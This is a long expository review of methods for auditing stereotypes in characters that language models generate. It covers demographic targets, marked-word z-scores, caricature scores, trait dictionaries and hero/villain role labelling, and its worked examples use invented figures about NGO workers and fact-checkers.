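Even if exact demographic figures existed for both jobs, it would be unclear whether a model should reproduce them. Zheng and colleagues asked six models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to create a CEO in the United States 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of real US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split between two categories would be 50%.

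They argue that nobody can call a batch fair or unfair without first defending one of these standards. An invented character has no true gender to get wrong, so a batch has to be judged by how the model distributes the chance of appearing in a role. The present workforce is a doubtful guide because it reflects unequal training, barriers to promotion and discrimination as well as people's choices. The accuracy of workforce statistics is not a reason for a model to copy them. They think a model should match the workforce only when someone has a reason to reproduce it, for example in a simulation of the labour market or a historical reconstruction.

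For an ordinary request that names a job and a country, they propose that the characters match the demographics of that country's residents. The target is the same for every job, so half of the characters who are nurses, executives or electricians should be women. They prefer this to giving each category an equal share, because equal shares depend on how someone draws the categories. If there were four categories with equal shares, splitting "Asian" into two would raise the target for Asian characters from 25% to 40%.

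The choice of target has a large effect on the results. Zheng and colleagues collected 51,840 texts covering six roles in 12 countries and scored how far the characters' demographics were from the target, from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no overlap). Measured against population figures, the six models scored between 0.51 and 0.61 for ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation together. Changing the target to equal shares raised or lowered the score by about 0.3 for a typical combination of role, country and attribute.

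The population target suits NGO workers better than US labour statistics do, because most countries publish figures on their residents but few publish figures on their NGO staff. However, it would give readers a false picture of who works in a hospital or a relief operation. Kay and colleagues found that changing the mix of men and women in search results can change what people believe about the real workforce. This is a reason to match reality if the goal is to inform readers, but a reason not to if the goal is to help girls picture themselves as engineers. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that overrepresenting women in high-status jobs could be seen as aspirational, but they regard showing nearly all housekeepers as Hispanic as plainly harmful.

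Who the characters are should probably depend on the purpose of the text. In a training exercise for new aid staff in Kenya, they should resemble the staff the trainees will meet, most of whom are Kenyan. A novelist writing a single fact-checker doesn't need a quota. A publisher that orders 200 short stories has more reason to care about variety than about an exact percentage.

This disagreement makes little difference when a model's output is all one gender. A batch in which every CEO is a woman misses all three of Zheng and colleagues' standards by at least 50 points, and one in which every CEO is a man misses them by at least 33. A batch can meet any of these targets and still be stereotyped. For example, a model could make half of its aid workers men and describe every worker as selfless and tireless.

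## Which words and traits mark a role

Researchers find traits that a model gives to nearly every aid worker, such as selflessness, by comparing the wording of text about the role with baseline text from the same model. Two methods from 2023 are especially useful. One finds words that are unusually frequent in text about a role, and the other estimates how much the text focuses on the role instead of the topic. Both began as tests of how models portray demographic groups.

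### How to compare two sets of words

Subtracting each word's count in one set of text from its count in the other is a poor way to find the words that mark a role, because a small chance difference in a very common word outweighs a real difference in a rarer one. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) showed this with speeches about abortion in the US Senate from 1999 and 2000. Even with an adjustment for how much each party spoke, the words that seemed most typical of Democrats and Republicans included "to" and "the".

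Ratios have the opposite problem, because they favour obscure words. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, but only 5.4 times for "baby" and related words. If only one party used a word, its ratio was infinite.

Monroe and colleagues corrected for both problems. They added some imaginary uses of each word to both sides, more for common words than for rare ones. These imaginary uses are called the *prior*, and they pull the two sides together unless the evidence of a difference is strong. They then divided the remaining difference by its likely error, which gives a *z-score*:

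δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

z = δ / √(1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a))

Here y₁ is the number of times the word appears in the role text, and n₁ is the total number of words in that text. The same counts for the baseline text are y₂ and n₂. The prior is a for this word and A for all words together.

In an invented example, "passionate" appears 60 times in 20,000 words by NGO workers and 12 times in 20,000 words of baseline text, with a prior of 10 for the word and 10,000 overall. With the prior added, the odds of the word are 70 to 29,930 in the role text and 22 to 29,978 in the baseline. The first odds are 3.19 times the second, and δ is the natural log of that ratio, 1.159. The approximate standard error is √(1/70 + 1/22) = 0.2444, so z is 1.159 / 0.2444, or about 4.7.

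The table adds two more invented words from the same texts.

| Word | NGO worker | Baseline | Prior | Difference | Odds ratio without prior | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,230 | 1,170 | 600 | 60 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| passionate | 60 | 12 | 10 | 48 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| lanyard | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Infinite | 1.2 |

"The" ranks first by subtraction and "lanyard" ranks first by ratio, but only "passionate" has a z-score above 1.96, the usual cutoff for a marked word. Even if the role made no difference, a word would pass this cutoff about 2.5% of the time, so about 50 of 2,000 words compared could pass by chance. The prior reduces that number, but a z-score of 2.1 is still much weaker evidence than one of 4.7.

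The formula also treats every use of a word as independent. Sixty uses of "passionate" could come from 55 stories or from a handful, and only the first would suggest a stereotype. Also reporting how many texts contain the word would distinguish the two cases.

Some very common words, including "of", "not" and "my", also passed the cutoff in the Senate speeches. Many researchers delete such words before analysis, but Monroe and colleagues object that this would also remove "her" from a debate about abortion. In text about fact-checkers, "not" might be worth keeping. The fictional Sarah Chen says "I do not do small talk" and, of the panic in the newsroom, "I had not". A batch full of statements like these would make her sound cold even without unkind adjectives.

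### Pleasant words in 2,700 personas

*Marked Personas*, by Cheng and colleagues, applied this formula to generated text. They combined five racial or ethnic groups with three genders and, for every combination, collected 15 replies to each of six prompts from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 2,700 personas. They sampled GPT-3.5 in December 2022 and GPT-4 in May 2023, so the results describe systems that are now several generations old.

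*Marked Personas* compared each ethnic group with White personas and each gender with men, rather than with a neutral "person", because English text online often treats White people and men as the default. A word counted as marked for Asian women only if it passed the cutoff against both White personas and men. The rest of the personas supplied the prior.

A double comparison would suit jobs too. A word could count as marked for NGO workers only if it passed the cutoff against both a "person" and an accountant. This would remove words that appear with any job title.

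The marked words included "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, "vibrant" for Latina women and "religious" for Middle Eastern people. The pattern also appeared in a set of fictional stories, 30 for each combination of ethnicity and gender. Apart from the group labels themselves, the only marked words for the default groups were "town" and "shop". Stories about the other groups had marked words and phrases such as "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard".

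An earlier study had asked Black and White Americans to describe themselves and to imagine themselves as Black or White. Cheng and colleagues compared these descriptions with the models' by measuring what share of the words in each text appeared on published lists of stereotypes about the two groups. The models' texts contained more of these words than the human texts did, but the people used a wider range of them, while the models kept to the pleasant ones.

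The lists also produced a misleading count. GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from the list of stereotypes about Black people than its Black personas did, because it called White men tall and athletic too. Because a fixed list can find only what its compilers expected, the lists missed themes such as resilience, which ran through the descriptions of Black women.

A list of insults would do worse, because stereotypes can be made of positive words. A standard sentiment program, which scores text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), gave the personas an average of 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4, and it rated none of the top marked words as negative. An insult list for the two jobs might contain "naive" and "corrupt" for NGO workers, and "biased" and "pedantic" for fact-checkers. It would find no matches in a batch that describes every NGO worker as "tireless".

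Marked words can also reveal overcorrection. In GPT-3.5's output, "independent" was a marked word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black personas. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this came from efforts to reduce bias, and argue that mentioning a quality only for groups that historically lacked it still sets them apart. Similarly, if a model kept describing fact-checkers as "surprisingly funny", "surprisingly" could become a marked word.

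### The method on newer models

The same words turned up two years later in five open models. In the self-descriptions that Lutz and colleagues collected, the ten most frequent marked words for Black women included "strength", "resilience" and "resilient". Those for White men included "straightforward", "computer" and "beer". The larger models Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B produced the most marked words, and the smaller OLMo 2 7B did best.

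Before counting, they discarded replies in which the model had answered as an AI assistant and removed demographic terms repeated from the prompt. An audit of jobs needs both steps. Without the second, "NGO" would probably top the list for NGO workers.

Researchers have since used the formula on other kinds of text. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the products that models suggest to different groups. Its worked example compares the word "rice" in suggestions for Asian women and for White men, and gets a δ of about 3.77, which means the odds of the word are about 43 times as high for Asian women. The example illustrates the calculation and does not measure how biased a model is. δ measures the size of a difference, so it should not be confused with a z-score, which measures the strength of the evidence for that difference.

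*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) compares models instead of groups, using two-word phrases from 145,090 texts. Typical phrases were "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply" for GLM-4-32B, and "you're just" and "stop trying" for Gemma-4-31B. In a comparison of Gemma's fact-checkers with GLM's NGO workers, the fact-checkers would seem curt and the NGO workers gushing, even if the job titles had no effect. The role text and the baseline therefore have to come from the same model.

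The topic of the texts can also distort the ranking. The most typical phrases for gpt-oss-20b included "merkle root", a term from cryptography, and the study attributes such phrases to subject matter as well as style. One safeguard is to calculate z separately on two sets of text and rank each word by the lower value, as *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) does with two benchmarks for AI agents.

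Ranking words by their lower score would work well with the two questions in the home test described earlier, one about a Saturday and one about unsafe water. Suppose, with invented figures again, that "clinic" scores 5.0 for NGO workers on the water question and 0.4 on the Saturday question, while "passionate" scores 4.7 and 3.1. "Passionate" then ranks well above "clinic", because the model mostly mentions clinics when they are relevant but describes NGO workers as passionate in answer to both questions.

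### When the role crowds out the topic

*CoMPosT*, by Cheng and colleagues, introduces a caricature measure to test whether a text still deals with its subject, which a list of marked words does not show. The measure requires three sets of text, shown here with an invented example about choosing a bicycle.

| Set | What the prompt requests |
|---|---|
| Role and topic | A forum comment by an NGO worker on choosing a bicycle |
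| Topic only | A forum comment by a "person" on choosing a bicycle |
| Role only | A forum comment by an NGO worker, with no topic given |

The first step tests whether the role makes any recognisable difference. A program converts each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A classifier learns from 80% of the texts to tell the role-and-topic texts from the topic-only texts, then sorts the other 20%. If its accuracy is near 50%, it does no better than guessing, so the role-and-topic texts cannot be caricatures and the test ends.

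The second step measures exaggeration. The marked-words formula finds the words that separate the role-only texts from the topic-only texts. In the bicycle example, these might be "community" and "hope" for the role and "gears" and "saddle" for the topic. For each word, the program averages the embeddings of the sentences that contain it, then averages the results separately for the role words and the topic words. Subtracting the topic average from the role average gives an axis that runs from the topic to the role.

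Each text then gets a similarity to this axis, from −1 (pointing towards the topic) to +1 (pointing towards the role). These raw similarities are hard to compare between topics, so the final score puts them on a common scale:

score = (role and topic − topic only) / (role only − topic only)

Each term is the average similarity for that set. A score of 0 means the NGO worker's comments are as much about bicycles as anyone else's. A score of 1 means they resemble what the model writes for an NGO worker when it has no topic. If the similarities are 0.30 for the role-and-topic texts, −0.20 for the topic-only texts and 0.40 for the role-only texts, the score is (0.30 + 0.20) / (0.40 + 0.20) = 0.83, so the comments are much closer to the role-only texts than to the topic-only texts.

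The measure would be less reliable for a topic close to the job. If a fact-checker writes about false news, "claim" and "source" could reflect either the role or the topic, and the role-only and topic-only texts would have similar values. A chance shift of 0.02 in the text's similarity changes the score by only 0.03 when the gap between those values is 0.60, as in the bicycle example, but by 0.5 when the gap is 0.04. Bicycles, funerals and birthday cakes are therefore better test topics for a fact-checker than misinformation.

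### General topics produce more caricature

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 with 15 personas, which varied in age, politics, ethnicity or gender and included a plain "person". In one experiment, the model wrote online forum comments on 30 subjects, each in a general and a more specific version, such as "cars" and "overcoming fear of driving". In another, it answered 30 questions from opinion surveys in a simulated interview. The researchers generated 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic.

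The classifier distinguished every persona from the baseline more often than chance, though it had some trouble with "woman" and "man" in the forum. In the interviews, its average accuracy was above 95% for every persona, so accuracy was useless for ranking them. The exaggeration score was more informative, with nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scoring highest in the forum.

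General topics produced more caricature than specific ones, with health, philosophy and religion, and education among the highest. Uncontroversial topics also scored higher than controversial ones. To check the effect of specificity, the researchers took health, the topic with the highest score, and narrowed it in five steps:

1. health
2. mental health
3. things to do for mental health
4. the best thing the writer did for their mental health
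5. the best thing the writer did for it during a very dark period

Scores fell as the topic became more specific. Length does not seem to be the reason, because the researchers found no link between a topic's length and its score across the other topics. When they swapped the interview questions and forum topics between the two settings, the trends followed the topics, not the setting.

A likely explanation is that a broad topic gives the model little information, so it relies on the only other detail in the prompt, which is who is writing. "Health" doesn't suggest any particular content, whereas a question about the best thing someone did in a dark period calls for an event. The experiment did not include jobs, but the model would probably also stereotype an NGO worker more when the topic is "some thoughts on water" than when it is how to disinfect a well. "Prompts that reduce stereotyped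 portrayals" covers specific topics as a remedy.

A text can score low and still contain stereotypes. When given no topic, GPT-4's "woman" persona wrote enthusiastic reviews of vacuum cleaners, while its other personas did not, so "vacuum" and "suction" became role words on her axis. Her comments on other subjects also contained gender stereotypes but scored low, probably because they had little in common with vacuum cleaner reviews.

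### Sorting traits into dimensions

Marked words come as an ungrouped list, and "caring", "gentle" and "kind" may each be too rare to pass the cutoff. A *trait dictionary* solves this by grouping words with related meanings. The dictionaries that Nicolas and Caliskan used contain more than 15,700 terms. Warmth divides into sociability and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness.

Each word gets separate scores for its subject and its direction. "Friendly" and "unfriendly" both count as mentions of sociability, but their directions are +1 and −1. The invented results below are for an audit that collects 100 trait words about each job.

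| Dimension | Fact-checkers: share / average direction | NGO workers: share / average direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 60% / +0.83 | 10% / +0.80 |
| Sociability | 10% / −0.60 | 45% / +0.96 |

When the model's output mentions ability, it describes NGO workers and fact-checkers as almost equally able. But it mentions fact-checkers' ability six times as often as NGO workers', a difference in emphasis like the one between doctors and nurses.

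Nicolas and Caliskan asked three models, all from 2024 or earlier, for single-word characteristics that most Americans would associate with categories such as accountants, lawyers, nurses, scientists and politicians. The models' answers emphasised almost the same dimensions as people's answers (correlations of 0.94 to 0.96), but matched them much less well on how positive the content of each dimension was (0.11 to 0.27). Human answers about morality were close to neutral on average (−0.02), while those of ChatGPT 3.5 and Mixtral were clearly positive (+0.27 and +0.42).

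The number of traits requested can affect the result. Sociability was the subject of 7.8% of first answers and 17.5% of fiftieth answers, although the order of the dimensions changed little. Asking a model for three adjectives about fact-checkers might therefore make them seem less sociable than asking for fifty.

Dictionaries work best on short lists like these, but they can still miscount. In a story, "cold" may describe the coffee, and a program that doesn't recognise negation counts "she was never cold" the same as "she was cold". A dictionary would also find hardly any traits in the sentence about the little girl who takes Elara's hand, though that sentence does more than any adjective to make Elara seem saintly.

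### Abstract wording

Stereotypes might also show in grammar and word choice. Psychologists have found that people use abstract terms for behaviour they expect and concrete terms for behaviour that surprises them. Someone who expects NGO workers to be kind might write "she is caring", while someone who does not might write "she lent him her coat".

Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, looked for this habit in six Llama and Qwen models. They collected stereotypes that people had reported about themselves on Reddit, such as a German who is always on time. The models then wrote short texts about people with the stereotyped trait, its opposite, or a random trait such as hating mice, both as a plain assistant and as 11 personas defined by politics or generation. The researchers measured abstraction by how concrete the words were, how specific they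 were, and how often the text contained a negation.

If models had the human habit, they would have described the stereotyped German most abstractly. On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), the texts that Qwen 2.5 72B wrote as an assistant averaged 2.99 for the stereotyped trait, 2.93 for its opposite and 2.96 for the random one. The other models' differences were also tiny, and negations appeared almost only when the prompt contained one. The personas made little difference, and a model writing as a Millennial described Millennials much as the personas from other generations did.

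The evidence does not fully support Sommerauer and colleagues' conclusion that all the texts are abstract enough to convey stereotypes, whichever trait the prompt contained. The Reddit comments consisted of stereotypes, yet they were more concrete than the models' texts, with an average score of 3.35. They were also much shorter, at about 27 tokens compared with 108 to 120 for the largest models. A more cautious reading is that these models write in a generic style about everyone, which would make abstraction a poor test for stereotypes.

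The researchers learned more by reading and comparing 720 texts by the two largest models. They found that the personas changed the content and that the tone was always positive. Some themes recurred, such as resilience to hardship in texts about marginalised groups. None of the three measures could have identified that theme.

### What the tools miss

The marked words method cannot separate words that describe a job from words that stereotype it. Comparing fact-checkers with auditors would remove some of the job description, since auditors also verify things. It might also remove a real stereotype, because a model that makes all careful desk workers humourless would use the same words for both jobs. Comparing fact-checkers with a "person" and then with an auditor shows which words disappear in the second comparison, and readers can judge whether those words describe the job or stereotype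 it.

The methods can also miss stereotypes that the baseline shares. Suppose "passionate" appears 60 times in the text about NGO workers and 55 times in the text about a "person". With the same prior as before, z is only 0.4, so the word is not marked. Yet the model may be calling everybody passionate far more often than human writers do, which only a comparison with human text would reveal. Diaries or interviews from real NGO workers could be used for this if they are similar to the model's text in length and purpose. Purpose matters because a fundraising letter, for example, will use a lot of passionate language whoever writes it.

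With small samples, the result can depend on the choice of prior. Fifty replies of 80 words, as in the home test, give only 4,000 words per role for each question. If "passionate" appears 12 times for NGO workers and twice in the baseline, a prior of 10 in 10,000 gives a z of 1.7, below the cutoff. A prior of 2 in 2,000, which has the same frequency but less weight, gives 2.2, above the cutoff. With 20,000 words on each side, as in the first example, the same change of prior only moves z from 4.7 to 5.0. It is therefore best to fix the prior in advance and collect more text, for example 200 replies, which would give 16,000 words.

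The caricature measure needs fewer texts because it uses whole texts rather than single words. Cheng and colleagues calculated that 28 texts per set would be enough for the classifier and 41 for the exaggeration score, assuming effects about as large as those in their experiments. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many texts.

### How readers should check the words

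People have to make the final judgement, and there is some evidence that they can make it fairly consistently. Deas and McKeown had language models write messages from users with particular traits, then showed the messages in pairs to four readers, who chose the warmer or more competent user. They asked the readers how other people would see the messages, so that the readers would be less tempted to give polite answers.

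They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The readers' choices matched the intended traits with a kappa of 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement was 50%, as it should be for an even choice between two messages, the readers chose the intended message about 88% of the time for warmth and 80% for competence. All four readers were researchers in language technology, so others might agree less.

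Correcting for chance agreement matters more for flagged words, because most uses may fall into one category. Two readers who each label a random 90% of the uses as job content will agree about 82% of the time, so an agreement of 84% would give a kappa of only 0.11.

Using another model for this job is risky. When Deas and McKeown asked three small models for their own impressions of a message's author, Llama 3.1 8B matched the intended trait 81% of the time for warmth and 65% for competence, where guessing would give about 50%. When asked about "me", the user, all three models did little better than guessing because they nearly always answered "warm" and "competent". Larger current models may well do better, but an auditor should test them against human readers first, especially since flattering stereotypes are the most likely to need checking.

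Two readers can start with 30 randomly chosen sentences for each word flagged for NGO workers or fact-checkers, with the job title hidden wherever possible. They then sort each use of the word separately. The table uses invented figures to show what they might find for fact-checkers.

| Word | Job content | Stereotype | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| source | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| meticulous | 17 | 12 | 1 |
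| cold | 0 | 11 | 19 |

"Source" can come off the list. "Meticulous" stays because 12 uses describe the fact-checker away from her work. Most uses of "cold" describe coffee or the weather, but 11 describe her personality, and those count. The readers should sort sentences from the baseline text in the same way, mixed in with the others, because the model's ordinary characters may be cold and meticulous too.

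At least one reader should know the job. An experienced aid worker knows that a water engineer carries test kits and a fundraiser normally doesn't, which an outsider might miss. A second reader from outside the profession is useful because insiders can believe myths about their own work, as the old joke that aid workers are missionaries, mercenaries or misfits suggests.

Lutz and colleagues warn against interpreting counts of marked words without also reading the texts. The readers should therefore also go through some complete stories, including a few with no flagged words. An NGO worker who gives her lunch to a child, sleeps on the clinic floor and refuses to go home fits the familiar stereotype of a saint, but "lunch", "floor" and "home" would probably never appear on a list of marked words.

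## Whether the role is cast as hero, villain or victim

A story can stereotype a job through its plot alone. In this made-up passage, no adjective praises anyone:

> The residents were waiting at the pump when the NGO worker arrived. She tested the water, told them it was safe and showed them how to clean the tank. They thanked her, and she drove on to the next village.

A second made-up version gives her the same work but changes what everyone else does:

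> The residents shut the pump on Monday and asked an NGO to test the water. Its worker came on Tuesday and found it safe. The water committee posted her result on the clinic door and reopened the pump that evening.

Only the first NGO worker rescues people who can do nothing but wait. Neutral wording can also cast a fact-checker as a hero ("She found the original photograph and published it, and the panic stopped") or a censor ("She marked the post false, and by evening nobody could find it").

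In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found this kind of stereotype about age. They had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B write 594 stories about "an older adult", "a younger adult" or "a person" in everyday situations such as online banking. The stories about older people often ended happily, but in about 55% of them a younger character helped the older one, and some helpers took over. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad."

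A protagonist can get help and still stay in control. Older protagonists solved the central problem themselves in 46% of their stories and younger ones in 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), an earlier study, found a plot closer to the NGO rescue in stories by Claude 2.0. A character called Jamal was in the weaker position 154 times and in an equal or stronger one only twice, and the credit for his success went to the people who helped him. The study calls this a white saviour pattern. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) reports that a character called Sarah, by contrast, was sometimes the top student and sometimes the one who needed help. The characters in these examples were students, and the model is several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models write about aid workers.

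### Schemes for labelling roles

Researchers studying human-written news developed most methods for labelling narrative roles. In a common scheme from policy research, heroes fix problems, villains cause them and victims suffer from them.

Stammbach, Antoniak and Ash made an early attempt to automate this in *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3* (2022). They gave GPT-3 newspaper articles about fracking and asked it questions such as "Who is the villain in the following text?" GPT-3 matched 63% of 57 human labels, compared with 33% for an older method based on word lists. It also named a hero, a villain and a victim in all 66 articles, although the human coders had found only 20 heroes, 20 victims and 17 villains. A labelling prompt therefore needs to offer "none" as an answer.

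*Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides three main roles into 22 narrower ones. The last two columns of the table show how the scheme might apply to NGO workers and fact-checkers.

| Main role | Narrower roles | NGO worker | Fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | Guardian, martyr, peacemaker, rebel, underdog, virtuous | Guardian who rescues a village, or martyr who ruins her health for it | Guardian who protects the public from lies |
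| Antagonist | Instigator, conspirator, tyrant, foreign adversary, traitor, spy, saboteur, corrupt, incompetent, terrorist, deceiver, bigot | Spy for a foreign power, or corrupt official of a charity | Deceiver who twists the facts |
| Innocent | Forgotten, exploited, victim, scapegoat | Victim of an attack | Scapegoat for a platform's decision |

A censor would have to be labelled a tyrant or a conspirator, because the scheme has no role for censors. It also has no role for someone just doing her job, because the annotators labelled only people and groups central to an article's narrative.

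The researchers labelled 5,856 mentions in 1,378 articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine, in five languages. Their agreement on the labels, corrected for chance, was moderate at 0.56, and only 0.46 for the English articles. Models were much less accurate on the narrower roles than on the main ones. XLM-R, a small language model that the researchers trained on the labelled articles, identified the main role correctly 75% of the time. GPT-4o, without this training, did so about 70% of the time.

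For the narrower roles, XLM-R had an *F1 score* of 42% and GPT-4o had 38%. The F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. With scores this low, a count of "martyrs" among generated NGO workers would mean very little without human checking.

In *Evaluating Taxonomy Free Character Role Labeling (TF-CRL) in News Stories*, Hobson, Ruths and Piper (2025) let models write their own short labels, such as "Resilient Leader" or "Scapegoated Visionary", instead of choosing from a fixed list. Crowd workers then ranked the labels for characters from 120 news articles and were not limited to one right answer. On average, GPT-4o's labels ranked 2.05 and trained students' labels ranked 2.78, where lower is better. The workers judged 97% of GPT-4o's labels faithful to the article, compared with 81% of the students'.

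These figures measure what readers accept, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracy that Mahmoud and colleagues report. In a separate, more comparable test, GPT-4o sorted characters into hero, villain, victim or none of these with an average F1 score of 88%, though the task and articles still differed from theirs.

Open-ended labels can separate characters that a fixed scheme puts together. A "tireless rescuer" and a "patient organiser" are both heroes, but only the first fits the stereotype of an NGO worker. But GPT-4o produced 31,192 different labels for news on five topics, and merging synonyms reduced them only to 25,458. The merging program also had trouble telling some opposites apart, such as "accuser" and "accused". For generated stories, it makes sense to count characters by the three main roles plus "none", and to use open-ended labels to describe what kind of hero or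 villain each character is.

Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, point out that two articles with the same hero and villain can concentrate on different roles, with one mainly praising the hero and the other mainly blaming the villain. Their annotators agreed more often when they labelled an article's components separately than when they chose its overall narrative from a list of 16 (63% against 37%). Asking several specific questions about a story should therefore work better than asking for its overall narrative.

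### How to count roles in generated stories

None of these labelling methods has been tested on model-written fiction, and Hobson and colleagues list fiction as future work. Unlike in news, the main character of a short story usually solves the problem, whatever her job, so a high share of heroes means little without baseline text to compare it with.

The following procedure adapts the methods to stories about the two jobs:

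1. Generate equal numbers of stories about an NGO worker, a fact-checker, an accountant and a "person", with the same event and length.
2. List everyone who affects the event or is affected by it, including groups such as "the residents".
3. Replace the job title with a neutral code such as "W", so that the labeller relies less on its own stereotypes.
4. Label each character as hero, villain, victim or none, and copy out a sentence that supports the label.
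5. Record who notices the problem, who decides what to do, who solves it and who only receives help.
6. Count each character once per story. Mahmoud and colleagues label every mention separately, which would give a name that appears twenty times too much weight.
7. Compare the counts for each job with those for the "person" and the accountant.

Sojib and colleagues used a method similar to step 5. They had Claude Opus 5.5 read each story in a separate session and state whether the protagonist, someone else or both equally solved the central problem. They did not tell it which model wrote the story or which age the prompt requested. They also did not check its answers against human labels, so anyone who copies the method should have two people label a sample as well.

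Random labelling errors usually make a real difference look smaller. Suppose that 82% of NGO workers and 48% of "persons" are really heroes, but the labeller misses 20% of heroes and wrongly labels 10% of the other characters as heroes. The measured shares would be about 67% and 44%, and the gap would shrink from 34 points to 24. A labeller biased towards labelling NGO workers as heroes is a more serious problem, because it can create a gap where none exists.

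### Fifty stories about a rumour

Suppose that, for each role, a model writes 50 stories about a town where people hear that the water is unsafe. This table uses invented figures and omits the accountant for brevity.

| Number of stories out of 50 | NGO worker | Fact-checker | "Person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main character is a hero | 41 | 33 | 24 |
| Main character is a villain | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Main character is a victim | 2 | 4 | 8 |
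| None of these | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Main character solves the problem alone | 36 | 29 | 14 |
| Residents only wait or receive help | 31 | 12 | 9 |
| Residents panic or refuse to listen | 8 | 30 | 13 |

The NGO worker is a hero in 82% of stories, compared with 48% for the baseline "person", a gap too large to blame on chance. The fact-checker is a hero in 66%, and this 18-point gap from the baseline could be chance with batches of this size. If the researcher stopped there, the model would seem not to stereotype the fact-checker as a hero.

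The last three rows suggest otherwise. The fact-checker solves the problem alone about twice as often as the "person" does, and residents panic or refuse to listen in 60% of her stories, compared with 26% in the baseline. Many of her stories therefore present her as the only sensible person in town. In most of the NGO worker stories, the residents just wait for help.

Some of this reflects the job itself. A fact-checker's job is to find out whether a rumour is true, so she will solve this problem more often than a "person" would. But she could do that job just as well if the residents were calm, and an NGO worker can test water while the residents organise their own supply. The other characters' behaviour is therefore better evidence of a stereotype here than whether the main character succeeds.

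Open-ended labels can then show how much the heroes vary. If 35 of the 41 heroic NGO workers are rescuers and 6 are organisers, the entropy of their roles is 0.60 bits. If the 24 heroic "persons" are evenly divided between rescuers, organisers and witnesses, the entropy is 1.58 bits. In this example, the NGO workers are heroes more often, but their roles vary less.

Three stories with a villainous fact-checker are too few to support any conclusion, but they are worth reading because they may share a feature, such as a plot about deleted posts.

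### Tidier characters, politer conversations

Two studies of generated characters suggest what such a count might find, though neither examined NGO workers or fact-checkers. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the protagonists of 4,400 generated stories with those of 200 stories that people had posted on Reddit. Eight models wrote the generated stories from prompts based on the Reddit ones. The paper's classifier, CASPER, uses a language model to sort protagonists by eight pairs of opposites from literary theory, such as complex or simple.

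The generated protagonists were more often *stylized* (idealised, exaggerated or conventional) than those in the human stories, and they changed more often. Most generated stories also resolved the protagonist's fate, while most human stories left something open. An NGO worker who arrives full of doubt, saves the clinic and goes home with her faith restored would fit all three tendencies.

Stylized characters include exaggerated villains as well as heroes. They were most common in science fiction and fantasy and rare in stories about everyday life, which may be closer to a realistic story about an NGO worker. The classifier is imperfect, with F1 scores of 68% for stylization, 75% for whether the ending was settled and 84% for change on 100 stories labelled by people. The models were fairly old and mostly small, with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B among the strongest.

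In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models invent social roles and then write chatroom discussions between the people who held them. The researchers call the roles idealised, mostly meaning high-status. Between 27% and 62% of the roles were professionals such as engineers and teachers, compared with about 10% of the world's workforce. Farm workers and labourers make up 40% of that workforce, but no model gave them more than 6.4% of the roles.

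The simulated conversations were more positive than human ones and contained fewer words of disagreement. Those from the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the rest, and o3's were about as positive as those in one of the two human datasets. The lack of conflict may come partly from the setting, since the simulated people had no goals and nothing to compete for, whereas a story about contaminated water has a conflict built in.

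The study does suggest another measure, which is how often someone disagrees with the main character and turns out to be right. For example, a resident might correctly tell an NGO worker that she is testing the wrong well. If this happens in 15 of 50 stories about a "person" but in none about an NGO worker, the model is portraying NGO workers as beyond criticism.

### Are they heroes by default?

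One hypothesis is that models idealise NGO workers and fact-checkers by default, and cast them as villains only when the prompt's political framing encourages it. No published study appears to have tested this for either job, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The first half fits the flattering words that models use for many groups and the agreeable conversations that Bian and colleagues found. It also fits *Too Good to be Bad*, in which Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 existing fictional characters. Another model scored how well each performance matched the character. The average score was 3.21 for highly moral characters, 3.14 for good characters with flaws, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and selfish ones. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a battle of wits between two schemers into a shouting match.

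A model may therefore write a devoted NGO worker more convincingly than one who pads her expenses. But Yi and colleagues assigned the models their characters, so the results don't show which characters a model writes when none is assigned. They attribute the drop to safety training, but they did not compare the same models before and after that training.

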